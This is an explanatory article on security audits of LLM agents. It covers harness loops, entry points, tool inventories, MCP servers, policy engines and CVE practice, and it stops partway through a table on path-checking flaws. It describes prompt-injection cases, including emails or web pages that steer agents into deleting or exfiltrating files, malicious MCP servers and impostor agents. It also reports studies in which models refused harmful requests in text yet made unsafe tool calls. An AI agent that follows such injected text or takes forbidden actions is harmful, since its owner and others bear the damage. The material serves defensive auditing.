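# Security audits of LLM agent systems: reading the code, auditing with several AI agents, and reproducing findings independently

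## What an agent security audit examines and when a finding counts as verified

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent combines a model with software, called the *harness*, that acts on what the model writes. The harness holds the permissions, runs the tools that execute commands, change files, send messages and fetch web pages, and passes the results back to the model. The agent often takes many such steps before reporting back to whoever set the task.

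A security audit of an agent looks for flaws that would let someone turn the agent against its owner or other people who rely on it. Much of the work is ordinary software review, because a harness is software and has the usual bugs in how it handles file paths, web addresses and logins. The model is the unusual component because it picks the next action partly based on whatever text reaches it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists delegated authority as the first difference from chatbot security, since a harmful output can become an email, a transaction, a code commit or a shell command.

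### How an agent turns text into an action

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, walks through the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. Other agents run on much the same cycle. With the permission check written out as a step of its own, one pass goes like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, the conversation so far and the user's new message.
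2. The model reads the prompt and generates a response.
3. The response is either a final answer or a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments (a request to list the files in a folder, say).
4. The harness checks the tool call against its rules.
5. If the call passes, the harness executes it, with whatever rights the agent holds on that machine or account.
6. The harness adds the tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again.

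The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call. A single request can trigger hundreds of calls, and Bolin points out that the output includes the files the agent changed as well as the closing message.

When a tool opens an email or fetches a web page, its result is added to the same prompt as the owner's request, so text written by a stranger can reach the model. An *entry point* is any place where outside content can enter the agent, such as a chat message, an email, a file or a tool's reply. *Prompt injection* means instructions hidden in content the agent reads, which the model then follows. Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role that indicates how much weight it should have, but these labels only influence the model and don't guarantee its behavior. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on agents in shared data spaces, cites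 evidence that ranking instructions makes models more robust but does not fully protect them.

The permission check is a different sort of control because ordinary code carries it out. The *policy engine* is the code that allows, refuses or asks a person about each action before it runs. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code. Text in the prompt affects what the model attempts, but the program enforces the permission rules whatever the model has read. *Subjects, Not Authors* calls the line between the model's decision and the resulting event the execution boundary, and holds that rules can be enforced only there. The paper cites a test of tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. When only the prompt restrained the model, the rate of unauthorised calls was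 48.5 to 68.5 percent. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced it to between 4 and 37 percent, and filtering the tools before the model saw them reduced it to zero. The zero is nearly guaranteed, since a model can hardly call a tool it was not offered, and that is the reason to do the filtering in code.

The same harness may also protect some tools and not others. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits file and network access. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. So a reviewer needs a *tool inventory*, a full list of the tools an agent can call that records what each can do and whose permissions it uses. The tools that deserve the most attention perform a *critical operation*, an action that can do harm if misused, such as running a command, writing a file or sending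 data out.

### Why the model's answers are not enough

Most safety tests for language models count how often a model refuses harmful requests in a chat. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those refusals carry over to tool calls. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, with each request written as a plain chat, a chat with tools available, and a chat with tools and more pressing wording. Twenty fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as those lacking a required authorisation. Across five openly available models, between 10 and 52 percent of the harmful requests that a model had refused in plain chat led to an unsafe call when tools were available and the wording was ordinary. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate, refusing about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat but making an unsafe call on roughly 150 of those 289 when it had tools.

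Command R had the lowest figure largely because it seldom used tools. It called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

These percentages need careful reading because the harness was minimal and the prompts with tools named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the tools. The rules also scored the calls the models requested, some of which a working policy engine might have stopped. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found a starker mismatch, in which models refused in text but made the forbidden tool call in the same interaction. They counted 219 such cases across six models even with safety reminders in the system prompt, though they acknowledge that in some cases the model may have made exploratory calls before it refused.

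The harness can also fail independently of the model. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *AGENTLENS* that a harmless output may lead to an insecure operation, while guardrails may block a harmful one. Suppose a model asks the harness to save a downloaded report under its publisher's title. The request looks harmless, but if the harness builds the file path from the title without checking it, the publisher can choose a title that gets the file written outside the intended folder. Or suppose a web page tricks the model into requesting a transfer of private files to an unknown address, and the policy engine refuses because the address is not on the owner's list. A test that graded only the model's text would pass the first agent despite its vulnerability and fail the second even though it blocked the transfer.

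Two checks that each work can still combine to create a flaw. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes attacks that Elad Meged of Novee Security ran on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own code repositories. In the pattern he describes, a harness approves a command because it only reads data, and a later stage publishes the output because publishing is the default. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they put secrets on a public page. Meged calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism". This is one researcher's account, given ahead of a conference talk, and his firm builds automated attack testing. But Anthropic paid him bounties and Google published an advisory, which is decent evidence that the flaws existed. His broader claim that the whole industry builds harnesses on the same mistaken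 assumption is based on three vendors.

### The threat model

A *threat model* is a description of who the attacker is, what they control, and what they should be unable to do. The usual attacker of an agent is an outsider who controls text the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a code repository, but nothing on the owner's machine. Other attackers start from a better position, such as a second user of a shared agent, or the operator of an outside tool server, who writes the replies that the harness feeds to the model. The reviewer usually knows far more than any of these attackers because they have the source code, the configuration and a test copy, and they have to keep that knowledge separate from what the attacker could do.

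A *trust boundary* separates parties or components with different rights, and the software must check input that crosses it. Behaviour counts as a vulnerability when it lets someone cross a trust boundary, but the same behaviour can be acceptable when nobody crosses one.

Suppose an owner tells her agent to delete an old draft. The model calls the delete tool, and the harness removes the file. A reviewer has nothing to report, because she had the right to delete the file herself. Now suppose a stranger sends her an email that tells the agent to delete the same draft. When she asks the agent to summarise her inbox, the model reads the email and calls the same tool with the same file name, and the harness deletes the draft using her rights. A log of executed calls might show no difference between the two cases, but in the second, the stranger used her rights to delete a file he had no right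 to delete.

Under OpenClaw's policy, whether the stranger's email exposed a vulnerability depends on the owner's settings. OpenClaw is an assistant agent that can run commands and send messages for its operator. Its published *Security trust model* lists the kinds of report that the project closes without action, including attacks that consist only of prompt injection and don't bypass a policy, a login or a sandbox. The project advises assuming that outsiders can manipulate the model, and limiting who can reach the agent and what it may do. If the owner's settings let the agent delete files without asking, the maintainers would probably close the report. If the settings required her approval and the agent deleted the files without it, the attack bypassed a policy.

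The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, use a broader definition that covers the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". An owner could fairly say that strangers deleting her files violates an implicit one. The rules also recommend treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, especially when the resulting behaviour is surprising or poorly documented, although defaults that are well documented and widely known may be exempt. OpenClaw's maintainers still have a good reason to prefer a narrower definition. If every successful manipulation of the model counted as a flaw in the product, almost any agent that reads mail would have a flaw that no patch could fix. A report therefore has to name the boundary and the written or implied rule that sets it, or the reviewer and the maintainers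 will judge the finding by different rules.

### Five claims inside one report

A *candidate* is a suspected flaw that nobody has verified yet. A *finding* is a candidate written up with its location, cause, conditions and consequence. Saying that an agent has a vulnerability can involve up to five separate claims, and readers easily take evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

| Claim | Method that can support it | What may still be wrong |
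|---|---|---|
| The defective code exists | Static analysis | The code may be unused or harmless where it stands |
| Outside input can reach it | Listing entry points and tracing a path from one of them to the code | A check on the path may stop the input |
| It runs under the default protections | A run in a test copy with the settings as shipped | The attacker may have gained nothing new |
| Its effect crosses a trust boundary | Comparing the observed effect with the threat model and the tool inventory | The project may draw the boundary elsewhere |
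| Someone else confirmed it | Reproduction by another party, or independent rediscovery | Both parties may share a mistaken assumption |

*Static analysis* means examining code without running it, by hand or with a scanner. It is good at confirming that a piece of code exists and matches the report's description, but much weaker at showing whether the code matters. For example, Lv and colleagues mention that Agent Audit, a static scanner, flagged dummy keys in test files as exposed credentials. Tracing a path from an entry point to the code reduces this doubt, and running the agent resolves most of the rest by showing whether the model chooses the tool call and the policy engine allows it. The CVE rules advise against counting well-documented changes that an authorised user made to the defaults as vulnerabilities, so a run with the protections switched off shows little about the product as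 shipped. A failed run is weak evidence against a finding, since the model may choose differently on the next attempt.

A run can show an effect, such as a deleted file, but it cannot establish that the effect crosses a trust boundary. Someone has to determine that by checking whose file it was and who was allowed to delete it.

A finding counts as verified once outside input, in a run with the default protections on, has reached the defective code and produced an effect that crosses a named trust boundary. Confirmation by someone else is a useful additional check because the person who found the flaw can easily miss a mistake in their own set-up. Such confirmation takes several forms, which differ in strength. A *validator* is a person or AI agent who tries to disprove someone else's candidate finding. A validator who only reads the code can reject a bad candidate but cannot show that a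 good one works in a running system. *Reproduction* means triggering the flaw in a running copy of the system by following the written report, which tests the report as well as the flaw. In an *independent rediscovery*, a second investigation finds the same flaw without having seen the first report. This makes it less likely that the finding rests on one investigator's misreading, but if both investigations only read the code, neither has shown that the default protections let the input through.

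*Recall* and *precision* measure how well a method does over many flaws. Recall is the share of known flaws that the method finds, and precision is the share of its reports that describe real flaws. If a scanner files eight reports on a test system with ten known flaws, and six of the reports each correctly describe a different flaw, its recall is 60 percent and its precision is 75 percent. Checking the reports is enough to measure precision, but measuring recall requires a complete list of the flaws present, which nobody has for a real agent.

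### CVE identifiers and severity scores

Published findings often carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which helps people confirm they are discussing the same flaw. It consists of "CVE", a year and a serial number. Organisations authorised to assign identifiers include software suppliers, open-source projects, researchers and companies that run bug bounties. As a rule, flaws that developers can fix independently get separate identifiers, and products that share the same vulnerable code share one.

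A flaw can be assigned a CVE without anyone having reproduced it independently. The assigning organisation needs "reasonable evidence" that the vulnerability exists, but the rules do not require a second party to reproduce it. If the organisation cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should lean towards assigning under the rules. The same organisation can both discover the flaw and assign the CVE. MITRE is a last-resort assigner, typically used when the supplier has no assigning authority of its own. It asks the submitter to identify what the flaw affects, categorise it, and express a good-faith belief that it is valid and unique. MITRE then assesses the evidence "to the extent practical" before publication, and says that disputes are more common after publication than before. An assigner can later reject a record because no vulnerability existed, or mark it as disputed,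 so a record's current status is worth checking.

A missing CVE identifier doesn't disprove a finding, either. Lv and colleagues triggered 44 flaws in running agents, 12 of which had CVE identifiers at the time of writing.

The severity score that often accompanies an identifier comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In its current versions, a score from 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and anything from 9.0 up is "critical". *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the United States' National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that CVSS does not measure risk. The database scores a flaw's innate characteristics and leaves out how much the flaw matters to a particular organisation. When a supplier announces a vulnerability without giving details, NVD staff assume the worst case and enter 10.0, so the score alone does not show whether a report describes the flaw.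 The Google advisory that includes Meged's finding also carries a 10.0, but in that case Help Net Security describes what failed. The harness did not enforce a restriction that the operator had configured when the command ran.

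## Listing the entry points and the tools

A finding is a claim about one particular system, so the reviewer first identifies that system precisely. An agent's behaviour depends on the harness's code and libraries, the model, the settings, and the machine and accounts it runs with. The reviewer records the exact version of each, copies the settings files, and notes who can reach the deployment and over which network. If the owner later connects a plug-in or switches models, some results may no longer hold, and the reviewer will need this record to tell which ones.

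The reviewer then makes separate lists of entry points and tools. In an invented example, the owner of a mail agent runs it on a small home server and talks to it through a password-protected chat page. The agent summarises her inbox, looks things up on the web and drafts replies. She keeps documents for it in a work folder. The harness has five tools (read mail, read file, fetch web page, run command and send mail) and no plug-ins. Her settings require her approval before the agent runs a command or sends a message.

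### Who can put text in front of the model

For every entry point, the reviewer records who can write to it and how the harness identifies the sender. The sender of a message may not be its author. For example, many agents accept webhooks, which are requests that another service sends automatically when something happens. A code-hosting site might send one when someone files a bug report. The harness can check a signature to confirm that the request came from the site, but a stranger may have written the bug report. Email is riskier because senders can forge addresses, and even a genuine address doesn't make the text safe to follow.

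When an agent joins a group chat, every member can write to it. Web pages, repository files and retrieved documents (passages that the harness looks up in a document store and adds to the prompt) reach the model when some step fetches them. They may have been written by anyone who can comment on the page, get a change into the repository or upload to the store. Tool replies, including error messages, also belong on the list because whoever runs the service behind the tool controls what they say.

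Some entry points are easy to overlook because they work with a delay. Memory, the notes an agent saves for later sessions, can carry a sentence from a stranger's email on Monday into a task on Thursday, when it looks like the agent's own note. A scheduled job runs instructions that somebody wrote earlier, often with nobody watching, so the reviewer records who can create or edit jobs. An agent that receives messages from other agents needs a way to tell a real peer from an impostor. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who registers a fake agent under a copied description. Other agents then accept it and send it their messages.

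The mail agent has three entry points:

| Entry point | Who can write to it | How the harness identifies the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's chat | The owner | Password login |
| Incoming email | Anyone who knows her address | It doesn't; the model sees the sender's address as text |
| Fetched web pages | Whoever runs the site, and anyone who can post on it | The encrypted connection identifies the site but not the author |

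The work folder is not on the list because only the owner puts files there, and the agent could add one only through a command she approved. The reviewer records this reason because it may stop being true.

### What each tool can do, and with whose rights

The tool inventory records each tool's effect and credentials, the arguments the model fills in, the files and networks the tool can access, and how much of the call reaches the policy engine. Auditors have to determine the effect by reading the code or watching the tool run, because the tool's description can be incomplete or wrong.

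| Tool | Arguments | Effect | Credentials | Files and networks in reach | What the policy engine sees and does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Search terms | Returns messages | Mailbox token | Her whole mailbox | The full call; allows it |
| Read file | File path | Returns the file's contents | Harness's user account | Work folder | The path; allows it |
| Fetch web page | Web address | Returns the page, and sends the site whatever the address contains | None | Any public site | The first address but no redirects; allows it |
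| Run command | Command text | Starts a program that can read and change files | Harness's user account; can also read the mailbox token | Work folder; no network | The command but not what the program then does; asks the owner |
| Send mail | Recipient, subject, text | Sends a message in her name | Mailbox token | Any email address | The full message; asks the owner |

Two of these rows list tools that can do more than their names suggest. The tool that fetches pages can also send private text to a site by including it in the web address. The tool that runs commands can read the mailbox token without calling either mail tool, because the harness keeps the token in its environment (settings that a program passes to the programs it starts).

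The columns match problems that testers keep finding in deployed agents. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) reports on six months of assessments by the company's AI red team, which attacks systems to test them. The team found four recurring failures in agents ranging from simple coding tools to always-on assistants.

The most common problem was a lack of access control. Several agents held an individual user's credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network, so a colleague could act with that user's permissions and often obtain the credentials too. The reviewer can catch this in the column that records how the harness identifies the sender.

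The second was tools that allow arbitrary code execution. Allowing only familiar commands gave limited protection, because installing a package or running a test suite executes code that an attacker may have supplied. Removing the command tool may not be enough either, because an agent can still run code if it can write to a settings file that another program later executes. The inventory therefore has to record which programs load the files that each tool can write.

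Agents also lacked limits on outgoing connections and could read secrets stored in plain text. The team found these two failures partly independent. Even where the network blocked direct theft, the testers could often lead the agent step by step into showing them credentials in the chat window. An agent's replies can therefore leak data to anyone who can log in.

NVIDIA does not say how many agents it tested or how many had each failure, and one of the sandboxes it recommends is its own product. The report is better evidence that these failures occur in practice than of how often they occur. An auditor can still check for each failure directly against a column of the two lists, without knowing how common it is elsewhere.

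### Building the lists from code, then checking them in the running system

The reviewer can draft both lists from the code. Entry points appear as routes (the web addresses at which the harness accepts requests), message handlers and scheduled tasks. Tools appear where the program registers them, often with a decorator, a label above a function that makes it available to the model. Configuration files show anything else the deployment connects from outside. To catch omissions, the reviewer then finds every place where the code adds text to the prompt and traces that text to its source. The reviewer also finds every place where the code starts a program, writes a file or opens a connection, and checks which tool leads there.

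Software can do part of this. *AgentFlow* (2026) finds tools, prompts and hand-offs between agents in source code written for five agent frameworks, and produces a bill of materials, or parts list, for the agent. Its developers report that, on 5,399 real programs, it found more components and connections than earlier tools did. Lv and colleagues' AGENTLENS also connects entry points to critical operations in a graph.

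A scanner that lists an agent's entry points and tools misses whatever it was not built to read. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that recognises 12 ways of declaring a tool and reads nine formats of MCP configuration file. In a test on 42 known flaws, it found 40. Both misses were in a sample of TypeScript and Markdown files, outside the Python code it mainly covers. Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found none of the ten flaws in MCP configurations because it does not interpret those files. Zhang and colleagues built both the scanner and the benchmark, so I would not expect the same detection rate on someone else's agent.

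*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) measured a similar gap. Established scanners found only 14 to 25 percent of the flaws in its benchmark of agent code. According to the paper, the scanners' rules mainly target conventional web and server software, which lacks prompt builders, skill loaders (code that loads saved instructions for the model), memory writers and permission gates. A reviewer can search for these four components by hand.

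Next, the reviewer starts a test copy of the system and compares it with the lists. The most useful record is the request the harness sends to the model, since it contains the tool definitions the harness is offering. The machine's open network ports and scheduled jobs are also worth listing. If a tool is in the code but missing at run time, a setting has probably disabled it, so the reviewer keeps its row and notes the setting. A tool that appears only at run time came from outside the code the reviewer read.

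*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 coding agents, found that six define all their tools at start-up and never change them. Others add tools while running. Gemini CLI can start an outside program that supplies more tool definitions, and Cline can connect and disconnect MCP servers mid-session, so an auditor cannot compile a complete inventory of either agent's tools from the source code alone.

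### Tools supplied through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol divides the work between a client inside the harness and a *server*, a separate program that supplies tools. The server may run on the same machine or somewhere on the internet. The client requests the list of tools, and the server returns a definition of each one, with its name, the format of its arguments, and usually a plain-language description. The harness puts these definitions in the prompt and runs its usual cycle, except that the client sends the calls to the server and passes the replies back.

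An MCP server belongs on both the list of entry points and the list of tools. It provides tools, and its descriptions and replies are entry points because the model reads them and someone else wrote them.

The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's tool list to change over time and to depend on the caller's credentials, so the reviewer requests the list once with each set of credentials in use. Two servers may both offer a tool called "search", because tool names are unique only within a server. Servers may also report the same name for themselves, so a safer label for each row is the server's address or file location from the configuration, followed by the tool's name.

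The harness's tool list may also be out of date. According to the changelog for the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, servers send change notices only to clients that opt in, and each list includes a hint about how long a client may keep it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A reviewer who queries the server directly might see a tool that the model has not yet been offered, or miss one that the harness still lists.

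A server can attach hints to a tool's definition. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describe four: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. The defaults are cautious, so a tool without hints is treated as one that may make destructive changes. But the server's author sets the hints, and nothing guarantees that they are true. If a tool from an unknown server has a "read-only" hint, the reviewer should test that claim before recording it in the effect column.

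Tools also change after the reviewer has listed them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and later versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5 percent of the initial tools and withdrawn another 22.1 percent. Most of these changes are presumably ordinary maintenance, but a malicious server can pass review with harmless descriptions and later replace them with malicious ones. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls this a rug pull. Clients at the time did not alert users when a definition changed.

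Checking version numbers can miss changes to a tool. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of successive versions in an MCP registry. It could detect changes to server descriptions, packages and addresses, but not to the tools themselves, because the registry keeps no versions of tool definitions. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same calls to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. From day 22 onwards, seven tools consistently gave responses that differed from the original ones, not counting three others whose responses changed because of the test set-up. Every server still reported its original version. A changed response is not evidence of an attack, since the service behind a tool can change for innocent reasons, but the reviewer's description of the tool may be out of date.

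Besides the version number, the reviewer keeps a copy of every tool definition and a few recorded responses to harmless calls, and compares them with the current versions before testing a finding. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed an MCP registry for 89 days and found that re-checking only the servers that have changed before misses descriptions that need review. It recommends tying approval to the exact content and also re-checking the whole list.

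### What happens when a row is missing

Suppose the owner of the mail agent sets her ordinary mail program to save attachments to the work folder. Anyone can now put a file there by emailing her, so files have become a fourth entry point, even though the agent's code and configuration haven't changed.

If the reviewer misses that someone other than the owner can write files the agent reads, the mistake will affect every later step. The person checking the policy engine will assume that the owner wrote all of those files. The person reading the code will trace paths only from chat, email and web pages, and if several AI agents share the audit, they will divide up the same incomplete list. Nobody will place a hostile file in the test copy. A second team working from the same list will probably miss the flaw too, and the teams' agreement will wrongly suggest that the system is safe.

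An auditor can defend against this by asking, for each tool that reads something, who can write to the place it reads from. In this case, looking inside the folder on the real server would be enough, because it would contain files the owner never put there.

### Ranking the 15 pairs

An agent with three entry points and five tools has 15 pairs to check. For each pair, the reviewer asks whether text arriving at that entry point could lead the model to call that tool, and what the text's author would gain. Fifteen pairs are manageable, but an agent with ten entry points and 40 tools has 400, so the reviewer needs to decide which to check first.

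In one simple method, the auditor scores each entry point by how easily an outsider can write to it, scores each tool by the harm a misused call could do, and multiplies the two scores. In the mail agent, email gets 3 because anyone can send it uninvited. Web pages get 2 because the agent has to open the page first, and the owner's chat gets 1. Among the tools, running a command and sending mail get 3, fetching a page gets 2 because it can leak text through the URL, and the two reading tools get 1 because their results go only to the agent.

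| | Read mail (1) | Read file (1) | Fetch web page (2) | Run command (3) | Send mail (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email (3) | 3 | 3 | 6 | **9** | **9** |
| Fetched web pages (2) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Owner's chat (1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The reviewer starts with the two nines, then takes the three sixes. The scores only set the order of review, so a six is not twice as dangerous as a three. They also leave out the approval that the owner must grant before a command runs or a message goes out, because nobody has yet checked that the harness waits for it. The low scores in the chat row depend on the password. If the chat page answered anyone on the home network, the failure NVIDIA found most often, that row would need a 3 as well.

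The grid's main weakness is that it treats tools one at a time. If a stranger's email leads the agent to read a private file, the stranger gains little until a second call sends the contents out. Willison (2025) describes a labelling scheme from Tim Kellogg that helps with such combinations. A tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it performs a critical action, and the operator tries to stop an agent from mixing the two colours. In the mail agent, read mail is red, run command and send mail are blue, and fetch web page is both.

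An agent that reads and answers mail has to combine red and blue tools, but the reviewer can still use the labels to decide which sequences to examine. The labels don't cover private data, though. The read file tool is neither red nor blue as long as only the owner writes to the folder, yet it returns the data an attacker would want. I would add a third label for tools that return private data, and move any sequence that combines all three labels up the list.

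### Comparing the lists with the OWASP Top 10

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December 2025. OWASP (2025) describes it as a peer-reviewed starting point for reducing the most critical risks, developed with more than 100 experts. After listing the entry points and the tools, the reviewer can check both lists against the ten categories, coded ASI01 to ASI10.

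| OWASP category | Where to look in the two lists |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Entry points that outsiders can write to |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Arguments and effect of each tool |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Credentials behind each tool |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Plug-ins and MCP servers, with their recorded versions and definitions |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Tools that run commands or write files that other programs execute |
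| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Memory and retrieved documents as entry points |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Messages from other agents and how the harness identifies their sender |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Only partly visible, as connections to other agents |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Only partly visible, as calls that ask a person for approval |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Not visible, apart from what the tools would let such an agent do |

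The last three categories concern behaviour that an inventory can't capture. ASI08 covers a single fault that spreads through connected agents, and ASI10 covers an agent that departs from its intended purpose, which can happen without a hostile message. For ASI09, the inventory shows that the harness asks the owner before it sends mail, but not whether she would notice a problem with the message, particularly if the agent has just told her that everything is in order.

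The categories also differ in the evidence behind them. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post announcing the list, names a specific incident for six of the ten categories, all but ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09. A risk without an example in a short post can still be real, and NVIDIA's testers repeatedly ran into borrowed credentials. But a category's place on the list doesn't show how often the flaw occurs.

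The reviewer should double-check any category that has no entries. The mail agent has no row for ASI07 because it exchanges no messages with other agents. The reviewer confirms this in the configuration and the running copy, then records ASI07 as absent in the version under audit. If the owner later connects a second agent to handle her calendar, that record will need updating.

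## Checking the policy engine

The scores in the grid left out the owner's approval. The reviewer checks that the harness waits for that approval by reading the policy engine's code, working out what answer each kind of call should get, and making those calls in a test copy.

### How the engine reaches an answer

A typical decision takes five steps:

1. The engine receives the proposed action, meaning the tool's name, its arguments and, ideally, which user or agent is behind the request.
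2. It normalises the arguments, converting different ways of writing the same thing into one form.
3. It compares the result with its rules.
4. It returns one of three answers: allow, refuse or ask a person.
5. The harness enforces the answer, running the tool only after an "allow" or a person's approval.

*Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness of the same name, defines the decision as a function, D(tool, arguments, state, policy), that returns one of those three answers. Changing any of the four inputs can change the answer, so the reviewer records all four for every test.

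The order in which the engine checks its rules can also change its decision. Anthropic's Claude Code checks rules that deny first, then rules that ask, then rules that allow, and the first match decides even if a later rule is more specific. Docker's agent software checks deny, then allow, then ask. Suppose the mail agent has one rule that allows messages to the owner's accountant and another that asks her before any message. The harness would ask her before writing to the accountant under Claude Code's order, but would send the message without asking under Docker's. Either order can work, but someone who copies rules from one product to the other could lose a safeguard without getting an error.

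### What a rule in code can guarantee

Instructions in the prompt influence the model, but it can still violate them. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls them "Pretty Please" requests and recommends enforcement in code wherever the policy is precise enough. A rule in code can block the agent's action, provided that the call reaches the engine, the rule matches the call, and the harness enforces the engine's decision.

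*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared written instructions with enforcement in code for coding agents. The instructions were a one-page rules file of the kind developers keep in a repository, and the code was a gate that blocked forbidden requests to a mock service. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. In runs with a neutral file and no gate, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45. Five attempts are too few to tell whether the rules file helped, and because of a scripting error, three of the four boundaries were never tested with the rules file alone.

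The rules file did have one clear effect, which Dhuri had not planned. It contained an instruction to use idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and another to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents followed the task, but Codex CLI added the keys, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. A policy engine resolves such conflicts in a fixed order, while different models may resolve them differently.

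Some products have a second model review the agent's actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended to either prompt users frequently or use a model reviewer that gave users little insight or control. NVIDIA's red team found that a reviewing model is unreliable in the same way as the model it reviews. An auditor should therefore note which decisions a model makes and not count them as guarantees.

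### Does every tool call pass through the engine?

Many harnesses limit which tools the model can call but don't check how it uses them. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public code of three agent frameworks: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose the tools, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default code carried out a scripted call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The account number had the right format, and nothing checked whether the account was approved. Mellafe Zuvic does not call this a vulnerability in the frameworks, since they leave the check to whoever builds the agent, but an auditor can't assume the builder added one.

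The auditor can test whether every tool call goes through the policy engine by setting the engine to refuse everything and then calling each tool in the inventory. Any tool that still works has a route around the engine. The auditor also searches the code for every place that starts a tool, because the test may miss a rarely used route, such as a retry after a failure.

A developer can also put a check where some tool calls bypass it. In the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude Code, a call passes through up to six steps, and the developer's own approval function comes last. Anthropic warns that a call approved at an earlier step never reaches that function. If the developer has listed a tool as pre-approved, a check for that tool in the approval function may never run. Anthropic recommends putting such checks in a hook, which runs at the first step.

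Even if every call passes through the engine, two tools may reach the same data under different rules. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code notes that file tools and shell commands can reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Claude Code's rules against reading a file cover common commands that name the file, but not a script that opens it. *Metis* (2026) concludes that a gate must report which routes to an effect it covers. The auditor can find these routes by sorting the tool inventory by effect instead of by tool name.

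Command tools are particularly hard to cover with rules because there are so many ways to write a command with the same effect. *GuardFall* (Ben Simon, 2026) surveyed 11 open-source agents and found the protection between agent and shell inadequate in ten, some of which had no command filter or relied on a sandbox that users could switch off. A sandbox that stays on is a better control because it limits what a program can do, however the command is written. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes intercepting a running program's requests to the operating system and judging each one before it takes effect. The interception is dependable, but a model makes many of the judgements, and these may be unreliable.

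### What happens on an error or an unknown tool?

An engine *fails closed* if it refuses calls it cannot judge, and *fails open* if it lets them through. Mellafe Zuvic's own engine, ScopeGate, is meant to fail closed. It refuses any tool missing from its policy and treats any internal error as a refusal. But an early version failed open on payments. It refused a payment if the amount was larger than a ceiling, but that comparison is always false for the special numeric value "not a number" (NaN), so the engine let it through. The corrected version allows a payment only if the amount is a finite number and 0 ≤ amount ≤ ceiling, so it refuses unexpected values by default.

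Whether an unlisted tool can run may depend on a setting elsewhere. In the Claude Agent SDK, the "allowed tools" list names the tools that don't need approval, and tools missing from the list remain available. In the mode that bypasses permission checks, Claude Code approves most calls to them too. A developer who lists only the reading tool and turns on bypass mode has therefore also allowed the agent to edit files and run commands.

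In the mail agent's test copy, the reviewer can add a harmless tool that no rule mentions, leave out a required argument, and damage the rules file so that it won't load. In each case the engine should block the call or require approval.

### Does the engine judge the same object that the tool uses?

The mail agent's read file tool takes a path from the model, and one rule allows the tool to read files in the work folder. The engine applies the rule by checking whether the path, as written, begins with the folder's name. The tool then passes the path to the operating system, which *resolves* it by following any links and any steps up to a parent folder until it reaches an actual file. Because the engine checks only the text of the path, the tool can open a file outside the work folder.

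| Requested path | Engine's answer, from the written path | What the tool opens | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary file in the work folder | Allow | That file | Allow |
| A file in another folder | Refuse | Nothing | Refuse |
| Starts in the work folder, then steps up and out of it | **Allow** | A file outside | Refuse |
| A link in the work folder that points elsewhere | **Allow** | A file outside | Refuse |
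| A file in a neighbouring folder whose name begins the same way | **Allow** | A file outside | Refuse |

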